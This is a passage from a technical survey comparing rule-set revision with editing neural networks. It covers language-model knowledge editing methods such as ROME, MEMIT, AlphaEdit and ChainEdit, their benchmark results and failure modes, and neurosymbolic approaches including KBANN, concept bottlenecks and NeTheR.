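If the loop ends, the verifier has proved that the finished network has the stated property, however unpredictable the training was. This is the best argument against the view that engineers have little control over what a network learns from new examples. For the stated property, SpecRepair's 28 repaired ACAS Xu networks have the same kind of assurance as an edited rule.

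The proof does not show that the edit changed the network as little as possible. The optimality result of Boetius and colleagues applies only to the chosen measure J, and only if each round finds a minimum, which SpecRepair's gradient descent doesn't guarantee. The 99.5% agreement with the old networks was measured on sampled inputs, not proved by the verifier.

Rules have this problem too. In the share-buying example, each of the four literals that satisfied the property changes between two and seven of the 32 recommendations, but an engineer can count those changes before choosing a literal.

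## Rewriting single facts in a language model

Knowledge editing is the neural network update most like changing one clause in a rule set, because the requirement is a single new fact and most of the change to the weights is calculated with a formula. Researchers usually write the fact as a subject, a relation and an object. For example, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) edited GPT-2 XL in *KnowledgeDebugger* so that it completed "Elon Musk was born in" with "Germany" instead of "South Africa".

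Most tests report three scores. Efficacy measures how often the model gives the new answer to the edited prompt, and generalization measures how often it does so when the prompt is reworded. Specificity measures how well the model keeps its answers about similar subjects, which tests locality close to the edit. The CounterFact test set uses false statements that a model is unlikely to make before the edit.

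### A layer that stores values under keys

A Transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers that its layers update in turn. One part of each layer, the feed-forward part, works in two steps:

    k = f(A·x)
    output = W·k

Here x is the token's current list of numbers, A and W are weight matrices, and f is a non-linear function. Many researchers treat this as a lookup, where k is a key and W·k is the value stored under it. According to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), any matrix can be seen as such a memory, so the same kind of edit also works on Mamba, which is not a Transformer.

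Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used this idea in a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). For the edit above, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record the key k* at the last token of the subject, "Musk", in one chosen layer.
2. Use gradient descent to find a value v* that would make the model answer "Germany" if the layer returned it for k*.
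3. Change W so that the layer does return v* for k*:

        W′ = W + (v* − W·k*)·(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The matrix C is the sum of k·kᵀ over many keys that the model produces on ordinary text. If we apply W′ to k*, the fraction cancels and the result is exactly v*. For any other key k, the value changes by:

    W′k − Wk = s(k)·(v* − W·k*)   where   s(k) = k*ᵀC⁻¹k / k*ᵀC⁻¹k*

So the edit moves every other value in the same direction as the edited one, by a share s(k) that depends on how much the two keys overlap. The same overlap determines the side effects of fine-tuning, except that here C⁻¹ gives less weight to directions that are common in ordinary text.

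Suppose that each key has only two numbers, and that ordinary text produces the key a = (1, 0) nine times and b = (0, 1) once. If the edited key is (1, 1), then s(a) = 0.1 and s(b) = 0.9. Without C⁻¹, both shares would be 0.5, so including it makes the common key's value change less and the rare key's value change more. No change to W can edit the value of (1, 1) and leave the values of both a and b unchanged, because (1, 1) is the sum of a and b, and its value is always the sum of theirs.

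As in fine-tuning, some overlap is useful, because a reworded prompt gets the new answer only if its key resembles the edited one. Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) with 7,500 facts and on GPT-J (6 billion) with 2,000. They report that it did well on both generalization and specificity, while each of the other methods failed on at least one. After fine-tuning, GPT-J had learned every new fact, but nearly 90% of its answers about similar subjects were wrong.

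Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, tested whether overlap predicts side effects. For pairs of facts, they measured the similarity between the unedited model's internal representations of the two subjects, then edited one fact and measured how much the model's output for the other changed. Across three models and five editing methods, the rank correlation between similarity and change ranged from 0.70 to 0.92. The overlap of gradients across the whole network, which takes longer to compute, correlated less strongly with the change (0.31 to 0.69).

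Baser and colleagues chose the 1,000 pairs for each model to cover a range from small to large changes, so the correlations may be lower for random pairs. The measure is still useful because an engineer can compute it before an edit and add the most similar facts to the preserved set. This search can also find facts that no person would think to check, as when an edit to a political fact changes an answer about music.

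### Editing many facts at once

MEMIT extends ROME to a batch of facts. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, give the usual objective for a model that receives one batch after another:

    minimise   ‖ΔK₁ − E‖² + ‖ΔKₚ‖² + ‖ΔK₀‖²

Δ is the change to W. The columns of K₁ are the keys of the new facts, and the columns of E are the corrections to their values. Kₚ contains the keys of earlier edits, and K₀ contains keys from ordinary text. The first term rewards storing the new facts, and the other two penalise changing anything else.

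This compromise has smaller side effects than ROME but also makes a smaller correction. In the two-number example, with the three terms weighted equally and no earlier edits, the edited key gets only 53% of its correction, while a receives 5% and b 47%.

AlphaEdit is designed to remove the overlap instead of penalising it. It confines the edit to directions that the keys from ordinary text hardly use. The idea comes from the null space, the set of directions in which a change has no effect on the preserved keys. In the example, the two preserved keys use every direction, so the null space is empty. AlphaEdit therefore treats directions whose use falls below a threshold as free. If b's direction falls below the threshold but a's doesn't, the value for a doesn't change, but b receives the whole correction.

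Yang and colleagues found that the projection does very little at AlphaEdit's default threshold. In Llama-3-8B, it removes only a few dozen directions, and switching it off hardly affected any of the three scores. A stricter threshold improved specificity but sharply reduced efficacy and generalization, because it removes some of the directions needed to store the new facts. Most of AlphaEdit's protection comes from another term in its objective, which penalises large updates.

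Their own method, FisherEdit, drops the projection and penalises changes to each weight according to how strongly the model's predictions depend on it, as elastic weight consolidation does in fine-tuning. The table shows their scores for Llama-3-8B after 1,000 sequential CounterFact edits.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 65.0 | 58.1 | 41.6 |
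| ROME | 33.8 | 36.5 | 68.2 |
| MEMIT | 48.0 | 47.6 | 52.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 90.2 | 73.3 |
| FisherEdit | 99.9 | 90.9 | 75.7 |

These are among the best results in favour of editing weights. FisherEdit also stored over 99% of the facts in two other models of similar size, although generalization fell to 71 in one and 80 in the other. The edits did little harm to Llama's general language ability. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 10.8 after 200 edits to 11.1 after 1,000.

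### What should follow from a new fact

In a rule base, changing one fact also changes whatever the rules derive from it. Take this small program:

    first-lady(X) ← president(Y) ∧ married(Y, X)
    president(biden)
    married(biden, jill)
    married(trump, melania)

If someone replaces `president(biden)` with `president(trump)`, the program derives that Melania is the first lady. Nobody has to edit that conclusion, because the program doesn't store it.

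Editing one fact in a language model can leave related facts unchanged. In an example from *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025), the edited model names the new president but still answers that the first lady is Jill Biden, whose name it may have learned separately. *ChainEdit* measures the problem with RippleEdits, a benchmark by Cohen and colleagues that tests the "ripple effects" of an edit. After MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B, the model stated the new fact 99.8% of the time but drew its logical consequences only 18.6% of the time. It scored 34.3% on questions that combine the new fact with another fact.

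ChainEdit adds the missing consequences by using rules to choose further edits:

1. Search Wikidata, a large public database of facts, for relations that often occur together. This produced 3,120 candidate rules, such as that a person's nationality is usually that of the country where they were born.
2. Ask the language model which of these rules hold generally, and keep those.
3. When someone edits a fact, find the rules that apply to it. If the new fact is that Alice's father is Carol, one rule implies that her mother is Carol's spouse.
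4. Ask the model who Carol's spouse is. If it answers "Mary", add "Alice's mother is Mary" to the batch and edit both facts.

| Llama-3-8B | New fact stated | Consequences drawn | Combined with another fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 99.8% | 18.6% | 34.3% |
| MEMIT with ChainEdit | 90.0% | 58.7% | 37.4% |
| LoRA | 100.0% | 23.7% | 41.7% |
| LoRA with ChainEdit | 99.9% | 65.7% | 51.0% |

The model still doesn't derive the consequences from the edited fact. ChainEdit works them out and writes them into the weights one by one, so it can supply only those its rules cover. Dong and colleagues mined rules for the relations in RippleEdits itself. They also tested each edit separately, undoing it before the next. A long series of edits with all their consequences would disturb the weights more.

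Dong and colleagues attribute the drop from 99.8% to 90.0% with MEMIT to a flaw in how it handles several facts about the same subject. A text-generating Transformer processes its input from left to right, so the prompts "Alice's father is" and "Alice's mother is" produce the same key at "Alice". The layer can store only one value under that key, but MEMIT computes a separate target value for each fact. With ChainEdit and a variant of MEMIT that merges such edits, the model output the new fact 98.2% of the time.

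The benchmark also causes part of the low score for combined facts. A question may combine the new fact with the city a university is in. If the model already had the wrong city before the edit, its answer counts as a failure of the edit even if it used the new fact correctly.

Edits can also change related facts that should stay the same. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *KnowledgeSmith*, applied AlphaEdit to 13 models with 1 to 123 billion parameters, using up to 10,000 training samples. They report that this happened often, especially when the edited fact concerned a broad concept rather than a specific one. With more samples, the edited facts could also start to contradict the model's other answers.

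### How editing damages a model

A single edit can ruin a model. When Benz and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-2 XL place China in Antarctica, the model's perplexity rose fiftyfold. Earlier work had found that this can happen when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. In such cases the denominator k*ᵀC⁻¹k* in the update takes an abnormal value, which makes the change to the weights far too large. In the China edit, the denominator was off by three orders of magnitude. An edit about Sri Lanka, whose name takes more than one token, did no such harm, and neither did one with "Germany" in the middle of the prompt. An engineer can therefore check the size of an update before applying it.

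A long series of edits causes a more gradual collapse. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used MEMIT to make 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3, in 20 rounds of 100. The edits and the model's general abilities held up for about ten rounds, then deteriorated quickly, and were almost entirely gone after the twentieth. With AlphaEdit, the model lasted longer but collapsed completely after 8,000 edits.

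To explain this, they split each weight matrix into independent parts by singular value decomposition:

    W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part takes the input's component in the direction vᵢ, multiplies it by σᵢ and outputs the result in the direction uᵢ. The parts with the largest σᵢ matter most. When the researchers kept only the strongest parts, which made up 5% of the sum of all σᵢ, the model retained about 63% of its performance on a set of language tasks. Random changes to the strongest directions did much more harm than equally large changes to weak ones. During sequential editing, the strongest directions gradually turned, and by round 20 they were nearly at right angles to their original directions.

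One remedy, REVIVE, takes another method's update and removes every component that involves one of the strongest input or output directions. The table gives scores for Llama 3 after 10,000 edits. ZsRE is a set of factual questions.

| Method | CounterFact: generalization | CounterFact: specificity | ZsRE: efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 9.4 | 89.7 | 35.7 |
| MEMIT | 55.0 | 48.1 | 0.1 |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | 84.6 | 62.2 | 83.5 |
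| AlphaEdit | 56.9 | 52.3 | 90.6 |
| AlphaEdit with REVIVE | 90.1 | 60.2 | 93.4 |

With REVIVE, the edited models kept on average 86% of their performance on the language tasks after 10,000 edits, and the method still gave large improvements at 20,000. It does not prevent side effects close to the edits, since specificity still fell from 89.7 to about 60.

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) looks for the weakness in the model's internal representations instead of its weights. These representations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. If an edit shifts them by c in a direction where they typically vary by r, the relative change is c/r. A shift of 0.01 is negligible when r is 1, but it is ten times the typical variation when r is 0.001. If successive edits push the same way, the relative change grows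 in proportion to the number of edits.

For ROME, larger relative changes were associated with worse scores on all four measures, with rank correlations between −0.86 and −0.91. For AlphaEdit, none of the correlations was statistically significant. Ren and colleagues call their account a falsifiable hypothesis and point out that a large relative change doesn't by itself mean the model will behave differently.

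REVIVE delays collapse, which makes it less likely that fragile weak directions in a layer's output are the main cause. REVIVE confines edits to the weak directions of the weights, which tend to produce weak directions in the output. If fragility there were the main cause, REVIVE should speed up collapse. This evidence is not decisive, because the two sets of directions are not identical.

### Harder tests

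High efficacy scores can depend on how researchers obtain the model's answer. In a common procedure called teacher forcing, they supply the correct answer up to each token and check only whether the model predicts the next one. Ren and colleagues instead let the edited models write freely and had another language model judge the answers. They also tested SCR, which stores new facts as text and adds the relevant ones to the prompt without changing any weights. The table shows results on ZsRE for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which is trained to reason before it answers.

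| Method | New fact stated, one edit | New fact stated, many edits | Unrelated questions, many edits | Reasoning from the fact, many edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 36.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.0 | 46.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| SCR | 85.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

AlphaEdit roughly halved the score on the unrelated questions, from 15.5 for the unedited model to 8.0. It did better on Llama-3.1-8B, which stated 69% of the new facts after many edits but still scored only 8.6 on reasoning from them. In the reasoning model, an edit could produce the right next token and then fail because the model's chain of reasoning returned to the old fact. SCR makes each answer slower because the model has to search the stored facts and read a longer prompt.

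Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, asked whether edited models had learned the new fact or only a link between two names. They made 2,000 edits with each of nine methods. One edit changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. When they then asked the edited model to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", it often still answered "English". They also edited with the negated sentence and tested with the ordinary one. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B gave the edited answer after MEMIT edits.

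| Test set | Edited with "is", asked "is" | Edited with "is", asked "is not" | Edited with "is not", asked "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 81.5% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 83.5% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 79.0% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 43.6% |

The way the key is chosen in these methods can explain the result. Because "not" comes after the subject, the model produces the same key at "Darrieux" whether or not the sentence is negated. The edited layer then returns the same value, and only later parts of the model can take the negation into account.

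Liu and colleagues write that all nine methods collapse on all four test sets, but their results for Wiki-Counterfact don't support this, since Llama gave the edited answer to only 4% to 8% of the negated questions there. They also report no scores for unedited models, which might well complete the negated sentence about Darrieux with "French". Some of these errors may therefore come from a general weakness with negation that predates the edit.

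In their other test, which avoids negation, they asked the edited model whether a statement such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" was true or false. After MEMIT edits, Qwen2.5-7B gave the new answer to 93.4% of the original prompts from Multi-CounterFact but judged only 37.3% of the statements correctly. If the correct judgement was "true" each time, as in this example, the model rejected most of the facts it had just been edited to state.

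The best results in favour of editing come from tests without such questions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test REVIVE on the newer evaluations, and FisherEdit was scored on efficacy, generalization and specificity. It is therefore unclear whether either method passes the harder tests.

Benz and colleagues found another sign, in a single case, that a model processes an edited fact differently from a learned one. In the unedited GPT-2 XL, an association with South Africa did not appear among the ten leading candidates for Musk's birthplace until layer 39. After the edit, "Germany" was already the top candidate at layer 24.

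### Which revision would be rational?

Tests of ripple effects assume that someone knows what an edited model should believe. Hase and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that this assumption is doubtful. Researchers have treated knowledge editing as a form of belief revision, and the paper lists twelve open problems with this view. The problems concern how to define the task, how to build benchmarks, and whether language models have editable beliefs at all.

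The task is hard to define partly because people want to make any edit they like, but many edits have unknown consequences. If an edit changes Elon Musk's birthplace to Germany, his parents might have lived there or only been travelling, and he might have grown up speaking German or left within a week. The edit doesn't specify which. CounterFact makes the problem worse because its facts are false. If China is in Antarctica, it is hard to say what a rational person should conclude about its climate or neighbours.

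The AGM postulates don't settle such questions either, since they often allow several outcomes. Dong and colleagues ran into the same problem when they wrote rules for ChainEdit. If an edit makes Alice and Carol siblings, they should have the same father, but the rule doesn't determine whether Alice gets Carol's father or Carol gets Alice's. ChainEdit stores both possibilities and leaves the choice to the user.

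With a language model, it is also uncertain what the model believed before the edit. Hase and colleagues note that benchmarks have used vague claims such as "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck". A model may label that claim true in one wording and false in another, so it is unclear which belief the edit should replace. They propose evaluating edits in a partly synthetic setting, where researchers can define the right answers more formally.

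## Networks with an editable symbolic part

It is hard to find where a network stores a fact or which weights produce a decision. A designer can avoid some of this difficulty by building part of the model from rules or named conditions, which people can edit directly, and using a network for the rest. How much such an edit guarantees depends on how the two parts are connected.

### From rules to a network and back

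Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik developed KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Network) in the early 1990s. As Koppel and colleagues describe it, the method turns a set of rules into a network, trains the network on labelled examples by gradient descent, and translates the result back into rules.

The liability clause from the share-buying theory, `product-liability ← popular-product ∧ unsafe-packaging`, shows how this can work. Let each condition be 1 if true and 0 if false. A single unit can then stand for the clause:

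    liability = σ(4·popular + 4·unsafe − 6)

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. If both conditions hold, the sum is 2 and the output is 0.88. If only one holds, the sum is −2 and the output is 0.12. If outputs above 0.5 count as true, the unit's output matches the clause on every input.

Suppose that training on new examples changes the unit to:

    liability = σ(2.5·popular + 4.5·unsafe − 4)

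Unsafe packaging alone now gives a sum of 0.5, which is enough to make the output true, while popularity alone gives −1.5. The extracted clause is therefore `product-liability ← unsafe-packaging`, so gradient descent has had the same effect as deleting `popular-product` by hand.

Extracting rules from a network loses information, because the numbers its units pass on are reduced to true or false. Suppose the unit for buying computes σ(4·demand − 4·liability − 2) and receives 0.88 for demand and 0.45 for liability. The extracted rules round these values to true and false, so their output is to buy. But the network's sum is 3.52 − 1.80 − 2 = −0.28, so its output is not to buy.

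The network is guaranteed to match the rules only before training. Training can change even the clauses that weren't edited, and a proof about the extracted rules doesn't apply to the network. An engineer who wants the proof has to use the extracted rules and accept whatever accuracy they have.

### The promoter contest

Researchers compared how well KBANN and symbolic methods recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene. The data set had 106 examples, half of them promoters. The theory to be revised classified none of the examples as promoters, so it was right half the time.

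One symbolic competitor was EITHER, which enumerates partial proofs to find the smallest set of clauses and literals whose repair would satisfy all the examples. Another was PTR, by Koppel and colleagues. Both outperformed a decision-tree learner that ignored the original theory, and PTR's lead over EITHER grew with the number of training examples. Koppel and colleagues attribute the lead partly to EITHER sometimes keeping one superfluous literal that PTR always deleted.

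KBANN also did well, but its rules had a different form. A KBANN rule gives each condition a weight and applies if the weights of the true conditions add up to more than a threshold.

| Method | Kind of rule | Size of the revised theory |
|---|---|---|
| EITHER | ordinary clauses | 78 clauses and literals after 20 examples, 106 after 80 |
| KBANN | weighted conditions with a threshold | 10 clauses and 102 literals after 90 examples |
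| PTR | ordinary clauses | roughly constant as examples are added |

EITHER's and KBANN's totals are similar, but KBANN's rules are harder to read. A rule that requires any five of ten equally weighted conditions would take 252 ordinary clauses to write out. Koppel and colleagues object that much of the original theory's structure may disappear in the two translations.

Koppel and colleagues then tested whether KBANN's accuracy came from training at all. They gave the original theory default weights, used no training examples, and scored each DNA sequence by how close it came to a proof. Of the 53 highest-scoring sequences, 50 were promoters. Labelling the top half as promoters and the rest as non-promoters was therefore correct for 100 of the 106 sequences (94.3%), which was better than any of the trained methods achieved with 90 examples. They conclude that KBANN's success on this task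 came from using numerical rules, not from learning.

The test used some label information, since setting the cut-off at the top half relies on knowing that half of the sequences are promoters, but a few labelled examples would have been enough to set it. The result suggests that the original clauses mostly contained the right conditions but should not have required all of them to hold. This supports KBANN's representation, although it also shows that training contributed little.

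All these figures come from the developers of a competing method. The data set has only 106 sequences, so each one changes accuracy by almost a percentage point. PTR's developers found that 13 of the sequences were unusual. Training and testing among the other 93 gave 99.2% accuracy, but training on those 93 and testing on the 13 gave less than 40%. PTR's developers also argued that KBANN trains too slowly for theories with many levels, but they report no KBANN result for the four-level artificial theory on which they tested PTR.

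### Editing a tree copied from a network

Many networks were not built from rules, but an engineer can still extract rules from one by running it on many inputs and training a decision tree to reproduce its answers. This method is called distillation. The tree's fidelity is the share of inputs on which it agrees with the network.

Editing this tree does not change the network. If a bank's network rejects certain loan applications and an engineer relabels the corresponding leaf in the tree, the network will still reject them because its weights have not changed. Even an unedited tree supports only weak conclusions about the network. At 97% fidelity, the tree and the network give different outputs on 3% of inputs, which could include every input on which the network violates a safety property.

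The engineer could throw the network away and use the edited tree. Alternatively, the edit has to be carried back into the network, which is the purpose of CoExplain, a system that Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Editable XAI*, designed for people without technical training. It works as follows:

1. Distil the network into a decision tree and show it to the user.
2. Let the user edit the tree.
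3. Convert the edited tree into a new network.
4. If the user asks for improvements, train that network on data, penalise it for departing from the user's tree, and distil a new tree from it.

The conversion turns each test in the tree into two units, one for passing and one for failing. The network combines two test results p and q along a path by computing max(0, p + q − 1), which is 1 only if both are 1. It then adds the values of the paths that lead to the same answer.

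Chen and colleagues call this conversion exact, and it is if every test gives 0 or 1. But to make the network trainable, they replace the sharp tests with the smooth function σ. Suppose a tree predicts a high income for people aged at least 40 and for younger people who work at least 45 hours a week, and a low income for everyone else. For someone aged 39.5 who works 44.5 hours, the tree predicts a low income. With the weights printed in the paper, the smooth network gives 0.38 for high and 0.24 for low, so it predicts a high income. Steeper functions would confine such disagreements to a narrower band around the thresholds.

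Step 4 can be cautious or thorough. In the cautious version, training may change only the thresholds, and the user can lock any of them. In the thorough version all the weights may change, and the loss has three parts:

    L = L_data + λ_b·L_behaviour + λ_t·L_topology

L_data measures errors on the training data, and L_behaviour measures disagreement with the predictions of the user's tree. L_topology is based on the tree edit distance, the number of nodes that must be inserted, deleted or changed to turn one tree into the other. Gradient descent can't be applied to the tree-extraction step, so a second model learns to predict this distance from the network's weights. These terms are penalties, so they don't guarantee that any part of the user's tree survives. One participant in the study complained that the program had dropped bathrooms and bedrooms from a tree for predicting house prices.

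The study had 43 participants and three tasks, each with four or five named inputs. The researchers created a conflict by training the network on one part of each data set and giving participants a guideline tree based on another part. Some participants could only read the network's tree, some could edit it by hand, and some could use CoExplain's suggestions.

| | Accuracy on the network's original data | Accuracy on the guideline data | Distance from the guideline tree |
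|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 78.9% | 49.5% | 13.7 edits |
| Editing by hand | 59.8% | 71.4% | 3.1 edits |
| CoExplain | 69.9% | 75.7% | 6.6 edits |

CoExplain lost about half as much accuracy on the original data as hand editing did, and it cut editing time from 7.2 to 3.4 minutes. The differences on the guideline data are less certain because the overall effect of system type was not statistically significant there.

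The distilled trees had an average fidelity between 96.5% and 97.5%, depending on the task. These tasks are favourable because the trees test features a person can understand, such as age or working hours. A tree that tested the brightness of single pixels would be useless to an editor, even if it matched the network perfectly.

### Concept bottlenecks

For images, a designer can have a network predict named conditions first and base the decision on those alone. Such a model is called a concept bottleneck:

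    c = g(x)          concepts predicted from the input
    scores = F·c + b  a linear layer that uses only the concepts

In a model that identifies birds, one concept might be "black wings". People label the concepts in the training images, and the network g learns to predict them. The concepts play the same role as the observable predicates in a rule set.

The final layer is easy to edit. Setting a concept's weights to zero guarantees that its value has no direct effect on the decision for any image. With ten true-or-false concepts, an engineer could check a property of the final layer on all 1,024 combinations. A user can also correct g's output for a single input, as when a doctor corrects a finding the network misread in an X-ray. But this leaves g unchanged, so it may make the same mistake on the next patient.

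Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models*, therefore edit g as well. They consider cases in which some concept labels in the training data were wrong, a concept has to go, or training examples have to be removed or added. In each case, they estimate the weights that full retraining would have produced. For corrected labels, the estimate is:

    θ′ = θ − H⁻¹·(gradient with the new labels − gradient with the old labels)

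Here θ stands for the weights of g, and H is the Hessian, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. This single step gives exactly the retrained weights for a linear model with squared error, but only an approximation for a network. The method then updates the final layer in a similar way, because the concept values that layer receives have changed.

The table shows results for a model that grades knee X-rays using ten concepts. F1 combines precision and recall, as it did for AutoSpec.

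| Edit | F1: retrained | F1: edited | Minutes: retrained | Minutes: edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change one concept label in 3% of the examples | 0.883 | 0.881 | 298 | 2.4 |
| Remove one concept | 0.845 | 0.841 | 259 | 2.3 |
| Remove 3% of the examples | 0.881 | 0.880 | 319 | 2.4 |
| Add examples held back earlier | 0.880 | 0.881 | 324 | 2.5 |

The edit is over a hundred times faster than retraining and reaches almost the same average score. But the edited and retrained models could still give different answers for the same patients. Lin and colleagues also chose the labels to change, the concepts to remove and the examples to delete at random, whereas a real fault often affects one kind of case. Their theory bounds the distance between the edited and retrained concept predictors but doesn't ensure that the model satisfies any particular property.

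The edit can also leave traces of deleted data. The researchers scored images by how strongly the model's answers suggested that it had trained on them. The average score for the deleted images fell from 0.0635 before the edit to 0.0521 after it, about four fifths of the way to 0.0495, the average for images that had never been in the training set.

### Concepts that carry hidden information

A concept's value may contain more information than its name suggests, because g usually outputs a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a model has a concept for unsafe packaging, and g outputs 0.95 for unsafe glass bottles and 0.75 for unsafe cans. If the final layer computes 10·c − 8.5, where c is the concept's value, it gives 1 for the bottles and −1 for the cans. Its decision depends on the material, although the model has no concept for material.

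This makes correcting a concept unreliable. If an inspector confirms that a can's packaging is unsafe and replaces 0.75 with 1, the score rises from −1 to 1.5, which reverses the decision even though the inspector agreed with the network.

Rounding each concept to 0 or 1 before the final layer would prevent this particular leak, but it would also discard useful information about g's confidence. With many concepts, the pattern of errors could still carry hidden information. For example, if g wrongly predicts a red beak for only one species, the final layer can use that error to identify the species.

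Removing a concept may remove less information than the engineer intended, since other concepts can carry the same information. Lin and colleagues removed the ten most influential of the 112 concepts in a bird classifier, and F1 fell only from about 0.780 to just under 0.755, which suggests that the remaining concepts supplied much of the same information. This redundancy helps accuracy, but it is a problem if the engineer removed a concept because the model should not discriminate on it.

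### Rules over the output

Sometimes an engineer can leave the network alone and correct its output with a rule. SpecRepair retrained ACAS Xu networks so that "clear of conflict" would not have the highest score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. A short program placed after the network can enforce the same property:

1. Check from the measured distance and speeds whether the property applies.
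2. If it applies and "clear of conflict" has the highest score, reduce that score to just below the highest of the other four.
3. Otherwise, pass on the scores unchanged.

The property now holds for every input, whatever the network's weights. The program changes the scores only where the network violated the property, so it affects as few inputs as possible, like the worked edit to the share-buying theory. It needs no solver or training, and it keeps working if someone later replaces the network.

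The rule edit works because a computer can calculate distance and speed directly, and it helps that the property concerns one input at a time. Zavatteri and colleagues, by contrast, required that a robot's score for mopping near a person in one scene never exceed its score for mopping near an animal in any other. A rule layer could enforce this by choosing a value t, lowering any score above t near a person to t, and raising any score below t near an animal to t. But many scenes would then get the same score.

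A rule that forbids an output doesn't determine what should replace it. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (van Krieken, 2024) gives the example of a network that predicts a traffic light is both red and green. Suppose the network gives red a probability of 0.6 and green 0.7. A rule layer that keeps only the more probable colour will report green. If the light is actually red, that output is dangerous even though it satisfies the rule.

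Such a rule can also guide training, which is how van Krieken uses it. If the loss includes the product of the two probabilities, the product's gradient is 0.7 for red and 0.6 for green, so training lowers the probability of red faster. If the light is red, training makes the same mistake, and van Krieken says only that the network will "hopefully" recognise the colours better.

### Adding learned predicates to a rule set

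When the available predicates can't distinguish the cases that matter, no edit to the rules will help. *Propositional Theory Revision through Neural Concept Invention* (Bocklandt, Derkinderen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeTheR, a system that can add a new predicate and train a small network to compute it.

In their example, the task is to find photographs that show a bird or a fish and were taken by Alice or Bob, except that Alice's animals must not be able to fly. The expert's theory is:

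    (Alice ∨ Bob) ∧ (hollow-bones ∨ gills)

Here ∨ means "or". The theory does not cover penguins, whose bones are not hollow, and it omits the exception for Alice. NeTheR can replace `Alice` with `Alice ∧ ¬hollow-bones`, which excludes many flying animals. It can also add a learned predicate as a third alternative alongside hollow bones and gills. Nobody specifies what this predicate should mean, but with enough data its network might learn to detect wings.

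NeTheR can determine in advance which answers a new predicate could change. For a predicate attached to a part n of the theory with "or", it compares the current theory M with a version in which n is always true. If both give the same answer for an input, the new predicate can't change that answer, whatever its network learns. For "and", the comparison uses a version in which n is always false. The set of inputs on which the two theories differ is close to the disabling set of an ordinary rule edit, except that training determines which of those inputs get a new answer.

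Before any training, the comparison also gives the best and worst possible results. In a toy case with ten photographs, the theory starts with an F1 of 0.55. Adding a learned predicate would change it to between 0.50 and 0.86, while the best ordinary edit gives exactly 0.77. The ordinary edit is better if learned predicates tend to end up halfway between their bounds, for an expected result of 0.68, but the learned predicate is better if they tend to get 80% of the way to the upper bound, for an expected result of 0.79. NeTheR estimates this tendency from the networks it has already trained and divides the expected gain by its uncertainty.

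Bocklandt and colleagues tested NeTheR on nine data sets. In the main experiment, they generated 216 target theories and damaged each one by removing variables. NeTheR raised average F1 on every data set, by 0.07 to 0.15. A neural network trained without the theory did worse than the damaged theory on seven of the nine. The setup helped NeTheR somewhat, because its limit on the number of edits equaled the number of removals used to damage the theory.

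In a second experiment, the initial theories were decision trees learned from data. NeTheR lowered the score on three data sets, none of which contained images. The table shows the average F1 gain from each kind of edit across both experiments. NeTheR used the validation data to decide which edits to keep, and the test data was new.

| Edit | Images: validation | Images: test | Other data: validation | Other data: test |
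|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an ordinary literal | +0.03 | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Remove a literal | +0.03 | +0.03 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Add a learned predicate | +0.05 | +0.04 | +0.14 | −0.07 |

On music and time series, learned predicates seemed to be the best edits when NeTheR selected them, but they made the theory worse on new data. Bocklandt and colleagues suggest that this happened because the networks behind these predicates were trained from scratch, whereas those for images started from a network already trained on photographs. The ordinary edits gave smaller gains but were much more reliable.

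The revised theory remains partly readable. An engineer can see where the learned predicate was inserted and which answers it could affect, but not what it detects. For example, a network meant to recognise birds by their wings may respond to the sky behind them instead.

### When the network gets the predicate wrong

Bembenek and Murray (2024), in *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers*, examine models in which a network turns an input into symbols and a rule layer computes the answer from them. In a standard example, the network reads two handwritten digits and the rule layer adds them. If the network reads a 3 and a 5 as two 4s, the model still outputs the correct answer, 8, even though both symbols are wrong.

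The error matters once someone edits the rules. When an engineer replaces the addition rule with a subtraction rule, a model that reads its digits correctly can subtract them without further training, but the model that reads two 4s outputs 0 instead of −2.

Testing the final answers may not reveal such errors. Bembenek and Murray describe a rule layer that checks whether two handwritten bits differ, combined with a network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. The model gets every answer right even though the network gives the rule layer the wrong symbol for every bit. If an engineer changes the rule to check whether both bits are 1, the new rule is correct, but the model gives the wrong answer for 0 and 0 and for 1 and 1. Its accuracy on the four possible pairs falls from 100% to 50%. Training on final answers alone can't rule out this kind of error, so someone has to label at least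 some of the symbols.

The same applies to a safety rule for a car:

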